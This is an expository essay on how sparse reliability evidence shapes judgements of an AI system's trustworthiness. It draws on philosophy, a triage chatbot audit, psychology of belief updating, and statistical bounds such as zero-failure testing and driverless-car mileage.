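# How sparse reliability evidence shapes judgements of an AI system's trustworthiness

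## Trust, trustworthiness and the evidence for them

An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it has the properties that make it deserve reliance. A hospital buying diagnostic software, a regulator licensing it and a patient typing symptoms into a chatbot cannot inspect those properties directly. They see only signs of them, such as a test score, months of use without an accident, the approval of a respected body or the developer's own report. These signs are usually few, and the seller often chooses which ones to publish. Philosophers, statisticians, psychologists and safety engineers have studied how to judge a system from such evidence, and they disagree about how much is enough.

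*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, defines trust as an attitude of the one who trusts, and trustworthiness as a set of properties of the person or thing trusted. Reliance involves less than trust, since it is the expectation that someone or something will keep performing as before. A commuter who relies on a punctual bus is disappointed when it comes late, whereas a patient whose doctor has deceived her feels betrayed. Durán and Pozzi explain the difference by treating trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers variously identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility.

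Some philosophers think that trusting an AI system is a category mistake and that people can only rely on it. Others look for a version of what trust requires beyond reliability that a machine or its designers could supply. Both views require evidence of reliability, because nobody has good grounds to trust a system they cannot rely on. A *trust judgement* here means a person's or an institution's conclusion about whether, and for what, to rely on a system, which is a definition both sides can accept.

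Reliability also has competing definitions. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines it as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) requires only that a reliable algorithm produce true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. A triage tool, which sorts patients by urgency, could meet Durán's definition while missing one emergency in five, but it would fail any requirement that a hospital is likely to write. Durán and Pozzi recognise this difficulty and ask whether physicians may go on relying on a generally accurate cancer system after it has classified one sick patient as healthy.

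Reliability is a system's tendency to give correct or adequate results across the cases that people use it for. The two definitions agree that it is a tendency, so it covers cases that have not come up yet. A tool that has handled ten patients correctly has a perfect record, but its reliability is still unknown. Inferring reliability from that record is weakly justified wherever future cases differ from those already seen.

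Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. ISO/IEC's list of its characteristics also includes safety, security, privacy and accountability, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on managing AI risk, treats being "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for the rest. ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". By that definition, a system that works very well is not yet trustworthy if nobody can demonstrate its quality. There is a case for separating trustworthiness from the proof of it, so that when buyers reject a good system for lack of evidence, their mistake can be described as rejecting a trustworthy system.

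Suppose a clinic is choosing between two tools that sort photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious. The maker of the first advertises 95% accuracy, measured on sharp, clear-cut pictures, but the tool misses many cancers in the blurred pictures that patients actually send in. The maker of the second advertises 88%, measured on similarly blurred pictures, and the tool is just as accurate in the clinic. If the clinic sees only the two figures, it will trust the first tool and reject the second, although only the second is trustworthy. People make the same mistake about each other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification, and whose patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know this. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is.

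Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that the field tends to conflate measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. A questionnaire about how much users trust a system measures their attitudes rather than the system itself, which an error rate does measure. They found no explicit step to verify or validate the trustworthiness under study in 34 of the 43 papers.

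### What counts as evidence of reliability

A *reliability indicator* is any test result, practice, record or endorsement that counts for or against a system's reliability. The term comes from Durán, who illustrates it with a microscope. Scientists believe what they see through one because its makers applied the laws of optics, the observer knows what to look for, and a competent community can accept or reject the observation. Durán similarly groups the indicators for algorithms into technical performance, fit with scientific practice, and acceptance by wider communities.

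In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how urgently to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published an outside audit after the launch, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 short case descriptions, ran each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance, and compared the 960 answers with triage levels that three physicians had assigned. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a statement from Mount Sinai, the team's own institution, describes the audit as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

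*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test score from the same data: ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of urgency for 80.0% of the 60 descriptions in their basic version. The data also allow a domain check, which compares an answer with what the field already knows, so a physician can fault the tool without statistics. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, is an emergency by definition, but in some runs ChatGPT Health identified the condition, labelled it early or mild, and recommended care outside the hospital.

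The classic example of a record of use as evidence is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software bugs its testing had failed to catch. Durán lists its limited validation, cryptic error messages and lack of any backup safety mechanism as indicators of its unreliability. A record of use can also count in a system's favour. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage.

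The ChatGPT Health audit shows how far one indicator can mislead. Across all variants of the four descriptions that were unambiguous emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (51.6%) advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. On the basic versions alone, the product missed one of the four emergencies. These two figures and the 80.0% are all correct, but a buyer who saw only one of the three would form a different opinion of the product depending on which one it was.

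*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that reliability comes in degrees, that no single indicator secures it in every context, and that an indicator that once seemed compelling can lose its weight as methods and standards change. Durán and Pozzi use the term "tyranny of the few" for the disproportionate influence that the available indicators gain when people judge from only a handful. They say it is still unclear how many indicators would be needed to prevent this.

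### How a set of indicators can be incomplete

Evidence is *sparse* when a set of indicators has too few observations, includes too few kinds of indicator, or lacks important results. In practice, there are five separate faults to look for, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

A test set may have too few observations to distinguish a good system from one that did well by chance. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both correctly chose the emergency department for every emergency, but there were only five emergency case descriptions.

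The evidence for a system's reliability may include only one kind of indicator, so whatever that kind cannot detect goes unnoticed. Durán's example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The network passed its technical checks. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, and its accuracy fell to 48% when Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels, as it should. A criminologist would have asked how the curve of a mouth could relate to a category that depends on laws and social conditions.

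Indicators may also share a source of error, in which case they go wrong together and ten of them provide little more evidence than one. The audit of ChatGPT Health, for example, required each answer as a single letter from A to D. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five other models on one asthma emergency, running each model 25 times in the letter format and 25 times in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text runs. Two Claude models got every run right in both formats. On the audit's own four emergencies, the effect was reversed. Six models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered a patient-style rewrite in free text, though every free-text answer counted as under-triage still recommended same-day care. It is therefore unclear which format gives the more accurate result.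 But scores that all come from one format are not *independent indicators*, meaning indicators whose errors have no common cause, and collecting more of them will not reveal how the format affects the answers.

Someone may have selected the results before publication. If a supplier tests a tool with a true accuracy of 85% on 100 patients at each of six hospitals and publishes only the best result, that result will average about 89% by chance alone. Durán adds that a developer can manufacture accuracy earlier, by choosing the input data and tuning the algorithm.

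Reliability results may also come from conditions that differ from those in which the system is used. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well on the US market, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' best diagnosis. Durán concludes that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another.

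### The hospital's problem

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital an AI tool that reads the intake notes of arriving patients and flags the emergencies. The supplier says that the tool is 94% accurate and that it missed none of the 100 emergencies in a test. The hospital has no other information about the tool.

Both figures are of some use. If the test cases resemble the hospital's own, 100 emergencies without a miss make a very high miss rate implausible, and the hospital can calculate the highest rate that remains plausible. If the 94% comes from the same test, every error in that test was a false alarm. Had the test covered 1,000 patients, the tool would have wrongly flagged 60 of the 900 who were not emergencies. At a hospital where only 20 arrivals in 1,000 are emergencies, the same rate of false alarms among non-emergencies would produce about 65 false alarms for every 20 real ones.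 But the supplier has not said how many patients took part, so the hospital cannot make this calculation.

NIST advises that accuracy figures should come with details of the test method and a realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use. It also wants measures of accuracy to cover false positives and false negatives, to take in how people work with the system, and to show that results hold beyond the training conditions. Against that standard, the list of what the hospital does not know is long:

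- How often the tool raises a false alarm. In the systematic review of triage tools, over-triage ran from 8% to 29% and under-triage from 2% to 17.2%, partly because studies defined a miss differently. A single accuracy figure hides both rates.
- Which emergencies made up the 100. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no misses in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, but 28 misses in 32 answers about a severe asthma attack. A hundred textbook emergencies could have given ChatGPT Health a clean record too.
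- What information the tool received. Adding laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, and intake notes may contain few of these.
- Who decided which answers were right. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to re-examine 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range for only six.
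- Whether the tool works equally well for all groups of patients. Even the 960 answers in the ChatGPT Health audit could not exclude a difference in under-triage between Black and white patients of anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points.
- Whether the test patients came from hospitals that had no part in building the tool. Testing on such outside data is called *external validation*.
- Who ran the test, and whether the supplier ran others and left them out.
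- Whether the version on sale is the version that the supplier tested. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that an update can change the output for an identical input while users go on relying on what they learned about the old version.
- What nurses will do with the flags, especially after a week of false ones.

No buyer fills in the whole list. A hospital that insisted on completing it would never buy a tool, and it may well not know how many emergencies its current way of sorting patients misses. The hospital has to stop collecting evidence at some point. One adviser might tell it to run more test emergencies, and another to look for a different kind of evidence. A third might have it write down its specific doubts and get an answer to each, while a fourth might start from the harm a missed emergency does and who is accountable for it. Their advice differs because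 they disagree about what would make the evidence sufficient.

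## How people judge an AI system from a few signs

The hospital's managers will form an opinion of the triage tool long before they have worked through that list. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people form confident opinions from a few signs, first with questions about coins, samples and strangers, and later with algorithms. Their findings help explain how the same limited evidence can lead one buyer to trust a bad tool and another to reject a good one.

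### From the system to the impression

People can't directly observe how trustworthy an AI system is, just as they can't directly observe a stranger's personality. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) starts from this comparison. People who meet a talkative woman in colourful clothes conclude that she is extraverted, and psychologists have studied when such conclusions are accurate. Schlicker and colleagues adapted that research into the *trustworthiness assessment model*, in which people judge a system from *cues*, pieces of information they take as evidence about it. A cue can be an accuracy figure, an odd answer, a certification label, the look of the interface or a company's logo. Some cues are reliability indicators, and others have nothing to do with how well the system works.

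In the model, an impression is accurate only if the cue is relevant and available, and the person detects it and gives it the right weight.

A cue is relevant if it rises and falls with the quality of the AI system. Performance on the task is closely related to quality, while a brand's popularity is only loosely related to it. A human-like manner tends to raise people's trust, but it may be unrelated to quality because a developer can give one to any system, good or bad.

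The tool's rate of false alarms would be highly relevant to the hospital, but the supplier has not published it. People often fail to notice that such information is missing. They also miss some cues that are public. A supplier might describe its training data behind a faint link at the bottom of a page, and a manager in a hurry will not click on it. People also look for what they care about, so someone who worries about privacy reads the terms of service that a colleague accepts unread.

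The manager then has to weigh what she has found. She may take 94% accuracy to mean that 94 of every 100 flags are real emergencies, but in the calculation above, about three in four flags were false. A failure at any one of these points is enough to spoil the judgement. For example, understanding accuracy figures doesn't help her if the supplier measured them on the wrong patients.

Schlicker and colleagues also treat trustworthiness as relative to the person judging. In their example, a novice finds a diagnostic system good enough at 85% accuracy because it beats her own performance, while an expert would want 95%. Similarly, if two users both require 90% accuracy in recognising melanoma, and the system reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the user who needs it for light skin. Two buyers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same cues and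 both be right, and nobody can say that a buyer trusts a tool too much without knowing what she needs it for.

Most buyers never test the system themselves. They rely on other people's conclusions about it, which Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues. For example, a developer tests a system and writes a summary, a certification body reads the summary and issues a label, a manager sees the label and recommends the product, and a nurse hears the recommendation. This saves a lot of work, and most people lack the expertise to read the documentation. But a secondary cue can be a deliberate deception, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or an honest mistake by a colleague who barely knows the system. It can also be incomplete. If the developer gives the certification body an accuracy figure but withholds the share of emergencies the tool catches, nobody later in the chain will see that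 share unless someone runs a new test. Everything the hospital knows about its triage tool is a secondary cue from the supplier.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes testing a cue by changing the quality it should reflect and measuring whether people's trust changes with it. If the supplier's tool got much worse and nurses trusted its quality badge as much as before, the badge would be a bad cue. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, applies the assessment model to impressions other than trust, such as how often a chatbot invents facts or how well it protects privacy. A user who judges one of these accurately can still be badly wrong about the other.

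The model shows where a judgement can go wrong. It contains no quantities, so nobody can use it to predict whether a manager with one accuracy figure will trust the tool too much or too little. That depends largely on how people weigh evidence, which researchers have studied in experiments.

### Small samples and large ones

In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) surveyed psychologists at two professional meetings. They asked the psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. They then asked how likely it was that 10 more people, tested and analysed separately, would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer close to that.

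Suppose the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed. A group half the size gives a less precise estimate, so the expected result falls from 2.23 standard errors to 2.23/√2, or about 1.58. The test's threshold for significance is 1.645, so the second result is slightly more likely to miss it than to pass it.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to an intuition that any random sample closely resembles the population it comes from. This is true of very large samples, by the law of large numbers. People also apply it to small samples, so Tversky and Kahneman ironically called the intuition a law of small numbers.

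As a result, people look for causes of differences that chance could easily produce. Another question asked what a doctoral student should do after finding a striking result in 40 animals and repeating the experiment with 20 more. The second result pointed in the same direction but was smaller and not significant, and the difference between the two results was well within the range expected by chance. The most common answer, given by 30 of 77 respondents, was that he should look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups.

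Suppose a hospital tries a tool advertised as 94% accurate on 50 patients, and the tool gets 45 right, or 90%. Someone will explain the gap by saying that the hospital's patients are older or its intake notes are worse. Either may be true. But a tool with a true accuracy of 94% makes five or more errors in 50 cases about 18% of the time, so the pilot gives no good reason to believe the tool is less accurate at this hospital.

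Mathematical psychologists who answered Tversky and Kahneman's questions gave practically the same median answers as a general audience of psychologists, so their training did not help. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that research experience would help either, because a researcher who finds a cause for every discrepancy never learns how much results can vary by chance alone. They recommended calculating instead of relying on intuition.

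Later work partly confirms and partly corrects this. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid people for accurate answers about simulated coin flips, beginning with 104 customers of a food court in Pittsburgh. On average, participants put the chance of heads at 44% to 50% on a first flip, but at only 32% to 37% after nine heads in a row. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak makes the opposite outcome more likely, and it also results from expecting small samples to be representative. However, fewer than half of the participants seem to have held it, and participants' beliefs about how many heads ten flips produce were reasonably accurate.

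Benjamin and colleagues also found that answers depended heavily on the form of the question. Participants in the first experiment put the probability of exactly five heads in ten flips at 20% when asked about each possible number of heads separately, but at 39% when the only choice was between five heads and any other number. The correct value is just under 25%. Some of the older evidence may therefore reflect the form of the questions as much as people's beliefs.

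Participants made the opposite error with large samples, judging them less reliable than they are. They gave a 53% probability to getting at least 13 heads more or fewer than 500 in 1,000 flips, when the true probability is 43%. If people make the same errors when judging AI tests, they will give too little weight to a test on 1,000 patients and too much to a pilot on ten.

### How extreme the evidence is and how much of it there is

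Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin argued that people make both errors because they pay too much attention to the *strength* of evidence and too little to its *weight*. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, and weight is how much credence it deserves. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer. In a test, the strength is the proportion of correct answers and the weight is the number of cases. Tversky summarised this explanation in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), and he and Griffin published it in full in 1992.

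Suppose a supplier sells two versions of an AI tool that look identical. On difficult cases the good version is right 60% of the time and the bad version 40%, and a buyer thinks she is equally likely to have received either. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that she has the good version by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of right over wrong answers matters. Four right out of four and 12 right out of 20 both give a surplus of four, which brings the probability that she has the good version to about 84%. A result of 60 out of 100 gives a surplus of 20, which brings it above 99.9%.

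A score of four out of four impresses most people more than 60 out of 100. Tversky reports that in problems of this type, people overestimated the probability of a hypothesis when the proportion was high and the sample small, and underestimated it when the sample was large and the proportion unremarkable. The same pattern appeared when people predicted behaviour. Participants who had briefly met another person were overconfident in predicting how that person would play a series of games, and slightly underconfident in predicting their own play, about which they knew far more. A short product demonstration can similarly give a buyer a vivid impression of an AI system they hardly know.

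In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) suggested that people usually know in which direction new information should move their beliefs but not how far, so they adjust too much to weak information and too little to strong information. They found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. The betting and market results are strong evidence because people made the error even when risking their own money.

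Augenblick and colleagues use "strength" differently from Tversky, to mean how much a piece of information should change a belief, taking everything into account. Both accounts predict that buyers will be too confident after four out of four and not confident enough after 60 out of 100. The accounts differ when buyers compare four out of four with 12 out of 20, which are equally informative. Tversky's account predicts that buyers will prefer the perfect score, but the later account does not.

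The form of the question also matters. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information and asked them either to infer a hidden state or to forecast a future outcome. People reacted too little when inferring and too much when forecasting. A system's reliability is a hidden state, and its answer for the next patient is an outcome. If the result carries over to AI systems, a nurse who has just seen the tool miss a heart attack will change her opinion of its reliability too little and her expectation of its next answer too much. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, built a model of limited attention that predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy information, a description that fits a busy emergency department well.

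Agreement between cues also gives people unearned confidence. Tversky links his account to a habit he and Kahneman described in 1973, in which people form an impression from the evidence they have and then predict an equally extreme outcome, without allowing for how much they don't know. Cues that all point the same way give a clear impression, and people are confident in it even when the cues agree only because they repeat each other, an effect psychologists call the illusion of validity.

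Redundant evidence can make a buyer much too confident. Suppose the buyer in the example learns of the four correct answers from the supplier's website, from a sales representative and from a colleague who saw the same demonstration. If she counts these as three separate trials, she has 12 correct answers out of 12, and her estimate of the probability that she has the good version rises from 84% to more than 99%, even though the tool has handled only four cases. Few people would make this mistake with the numbers written out, but it is much harder to avoid when the cues are a good review, a respected customer and a certificate, and the buyer doesn't know that all three trace back to the same test.

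### When people trust AI too much and when too little

The experiments on AI systems are fairly consistent with this, though most of them are old. Schlicker and colleagues conclude from three studies, the earliest by Yin and colleagues in 2019, that lay people seem to judge a system more by a few personal experiences than by the results of large-scale tests. If that is right, a buyer will be influenced more by her first afternoon using a product than by the supplier's test on thousands of patients.

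When a user has seen an AI system handle only a few cases, whether she trusts it too much or too little is partly luck. If many users each try a tool that is right 80% of the time on five cases, about a third of them will see it answer all five correctly, and about a quarter will see at least two mistakes. The first group will tend to trust it too much and the second too little, although they all used the same tool and reasoned equally carefully.

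People give particular weight to errors they see. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to underrate a system after seeing it fail. Other researchers found in 2008 that an error counts for more early in someone's experience with a system than it does later. The opposite tendency, *automation bias*, includes initially overestimating what a system can do on certain tasks. Together, these findings suggest that people often trust a system too much at first, then too little after an early mistake. Users who know little about the task are more likely to start with too much trust, because they may take a polished interface or a famous logo as a sign of accuracy. People who can do the task unaided seem better able to recognise when a system is failing.

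All of this research appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it is unclear how much of it holds for systems that answer questions on any subject in fluent prose. One difference is that users never notice many of these systems' mistakes. Someone whom ChatGPT Health wrongly advises to wait until tomorrow to see a doctor may recover anyway and count the episode as a success. Algorithm aversion requires an error that the user notices, so hidden errors do not correct excessive trust.

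People also respond to the promise of evidence. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, wrote 128 short descriptions of decisions involving AI, half about planning someone's meals and half about setting a prison sentence. The descriptions varied in seven respects, such as whether the AI or a human made the final decision. Each of the 320 participants rated two descriptions. Participants gave higher trust ratings when the description included information about how the developers had trained and tested the model.

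The descriptions contained no test results, only a statement that the amount of test data and the model's accuracy would be made available. Participants trusted the process more even though they didn't know whether the accuracy was 60% or 99%. Their reaction was somewhat reasonable, since a developer who agrees to publish its results has less room to hide bad ones. But a buyer who is reassured that a supplier has a test report, and doesn't read it, has learned very little about the tool.

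In a newer study, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues used the assessment model to examine how people judged one kind of AI system. Some participants didn't trust it at all, some trusted it completely, and many trusted it only under certain conditions. They compared the system with different benchmarks, had different theories of how it worked and looked for different cues. Whether third parties were involved in developing and testing it was crucial to their judgements. Relying on this cue is sensible if the third party ran its own test, but if it only repeated the developer's figures, its involvement is again a redundant cue.

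Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to catch misplaced trust as it happens. They built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that continuously estimates how much the user trusts it and how much trust it deserves, and steps in when the gap becomes too wide. Over fifteen sessions and 144 recorded steps, users sometimes trusted the chatbot too much. The system's rules prescribed explanations for such cases, but corrections narrowed the gap all six times they were used.

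Six out of six is an extreme result from a small sample, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what caused the change. The result is consistent with the older finding that people react to mistakes they can see. Ding and colleagues also found a flaw in their own design. The chatbot's estimate of how much trust it deserved started from a general benchmark score rather than evidence about the task at hand. A hospital that judges its triage tool by the supplier's 94% figure is also starting from a general score.

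### From the laboratory to the hospital

None of these experiments involved a purchasing committee. In a problem about coins, the researcher knows the right answer and gives the participant all the relevant information. A hospital has to decide without anyone knowing the right answer, but it can ask the supplier for more information and will usually discuss the matter among several people, some of whom have used similar products. The stakes in the laboratory are also low. Benjamin and colleagues describe their payments as weak incentives, and Ashoori and Weisz's participants rated imaginary decisions. The betting and financial markets in Augenblick and colleagues' study are the best evidence that people still make the basic errors when the outcome matters, but setting a market price is very different from making a decision about triage.

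Most participants also encountered the system only briefly. In Ashoori and Weisz's study, the median participant spent about 16 minutes on the whole task. Schlicker and colleagues expect people who use a system every day to adjust quickly how they weigh its cues, but they leave open whether the result is better judgement or mere habit. A nurse in her second month with the tool has seen hundreds of its flags, and she may have learned when to ignore them or may have stopped looking at them.

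Measures of trust are weaker than the theory. Researchers mostly use questionnaires, and the most common one has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five distrust. Many studies reverse the answers to the five distrust statements and average all 12 into one score. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and had them fill in this questionnaire. The answers did not support a single scale and fitted much better with two, one for trust and one for distrust, which can vary separately.

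An average score can hide differences between users, which limits what researchers can conclude from such studies. A user who finds a tool dependable on most days but was alarmed by one very bad answer may get a middling score, just like a user who has no opinion. Yet the first user has learned something about the tool and will probably watch it more closely.

Some researchers avoid questionnaires and count how often people follow a system's advice. That measures reliance, which can be higher or lower than trust. A surgeon may trust a system and still do the work herself because a mistake would be fatal. A clerk may follow advice he doubts because he has no time to check it. In Ding and colleagues' chatbot, the estimate of a user's trust is based about 85% on such behaviour and the rest on the user's own ratings. A lawyer who accepts an answer because her deadline is in ten minutes would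 therefore be counted mainly as trusting it.

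## The view that a long enough test record suffices

The adviser who told the hospital to run more test emergencies would follow Tversky and Kahneman's advice and calculate whether there have been enough trials. On this view, the evidence is sufficient once the trials rule out a failure rate too high for the hospital to accept, and nobody needs to know anything else about the tool.

On this view, reliability is a rate, such as two missed emergencies per hundred, which people can estimate by counting. Counting works the same way whether a neural network, a nurse or a printed checklist sorts patients. This matters for AI systems because their developers often cannot explain a particular answer, and a convincing explanation of how a system works can still be wrong. A buyer can also decide before the test how many cases to require, so that a perfect score on only four does not sway the decision.

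### What a test without failures rules out

If a tool misses a proportion p of emergencies and the cases are independent, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tool that misses 10% of emergencies would catch 100 in a row about three times in 100,000 attempts, while one that misses 1% would do so 37% of the time. The supplier's clean result therefore almost rules out a 10% miss rate but is quite compatible with a 1% miss rate.

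A statistician can set an upper bound on the miss rate by finding the rate p at which a clean result over n emergencies would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the supplier's 100 emergencies, the bound is 2.95%. If the hospital treats 1,000 emergencies a year, the test is consistent with anything from no misses to almost 30 a year.

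The same formula gives the size of test a buyer should ask for. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% takes 299 emergencies without a miss, and showing at most 0.1% takes 2,995. To support the 1% claim, the supplier would need 473 emergencies if the system missed one, and 628 if it missed two. The formula does not determine how low a miss rate the hospital should demand.

The 95% means that a tool missing more than 3% of emergencies would produce a clean result in fewer than one test in 20. If a hundred suppliers with bad tools each ran the test, a few would pass. The figure is easily misread as a 95% chance that the tool misses fewer than 3% of emergencies.

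The bound also holds only if the cases are independent. The ChatGPT Health audit, for example, used many variants of a few emergency descriptions. If the supplier's 100 emergencies were 25 variants of each of four descriptions, and the tool always treated variants of the same description alike, the test would amount to four trials. With no failures in four trials, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 53%.

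### Putting a number on a thin record

Three correct answers out of three and 98 out of 98 are both perfect scores. A *beta distribution* shows how they differ as evidence. It is a curve that assigns a plausibility to every possible success rate between 0 and 1. If someone starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and then sees r successes and s failures, their curve becomes proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^s, where p here is the success rate. After three successes, the curve is highest at 1 but very wide, and they can be 95% sure only that the success rate is above 47%. After 98 successes, they can be 95% sure that it is above 97%. Unlike the bound in the last section, these are probabilities about the tool itself, but they depend on the assumption that all rates were equally plausible at the start.

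*Subjective logic*, a formal system for reasoning from incomplete evidence, reduces the curve to three numbers that add up to 1. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, give the standard formulas:

- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The weight W controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks and is usually set to 2. Three successes then give a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4, while 98 successes give 0.98 and 0.02. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives the average of the beta curve, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

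The three numbers are most useful for distinguishing a lack of evidence from evidence of poor performance. An untested tool has an uncertainty of 1. A tool with 49 successes and 49 failures has a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Both have an expected success rate of 50%, but a buyer should test the first and reject the second.

The method also has rules for combining sources. In Ouattara and colleagues' example of two cameras, an analyst should add up the evidence if the cameras cover different angles and average it if they share angles. For the buyer who heard about the same four correct answers three times, adding the reports gives an uncertainty of 0.14, while averaging them, which is correct here, gives 0.33. The formulas don't determine which rule applies, so the buyer has to find out where the reports came from.

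The same group tested how these values change with the amount of evidence in *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic* (2025). They took a set of images, each labelled by 50 people, and counted agreement with the majority label as a success. For an image on which 46 people agreed and four did not, belief was 0.885, disbelief 0.077 and uncertainty 0.038. They then kept the majority label and reduced the number of people. When the number of labels per image fell from 50 to five, average uncertainty rose from 0.04 to 0.29 and average belief fell from 0.92 to 0.69, although people disagreed no more than before.

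For small samples, these figures depend heavily on the choice of W. If W is 10 instead of 2, three successes give a belief of 0.23, while 98 successes still give 0.91. An uncertainty of 0.4 is therefore useful for comparing one short record with another, but it is a poor basis for a rule such as "buy if uncertainty is below 0.4".

### How many miles make a driverless car safe

Driverless cars are a good test of the statistical view because the failures that matter most are rare and the trials are easy to count. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated every mile as a trial and asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

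Kalra and Paddock began with the zero-failure formula, by which cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the required distance to 64 million miles.

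A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably have some fatal crashes, so the next calculation is how many miles it must drive for researchers to estimate its death rate. The relative error of a count shrinks with the square root of the count. To be 95% confident that their estimate is within 20% of the true rate, researchers have to observe (1.96/0.2)² deaths, or about 96. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have that many in 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have to drive farther, which makes its death rate harder to measure.

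Finally, they calculated how many miles it would take to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a study of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
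|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is 20% lower (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They also thought their figures were optimistic, because they had assumed a fixed death rate for human drivers. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet tested over decades would end up being compared with an outdated rate.

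When they wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now publishes its own crash record, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure reflects about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three leaves some uncertainty, but the standard method for counts of rare events gives a plausible range of 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is only 15% of 58.

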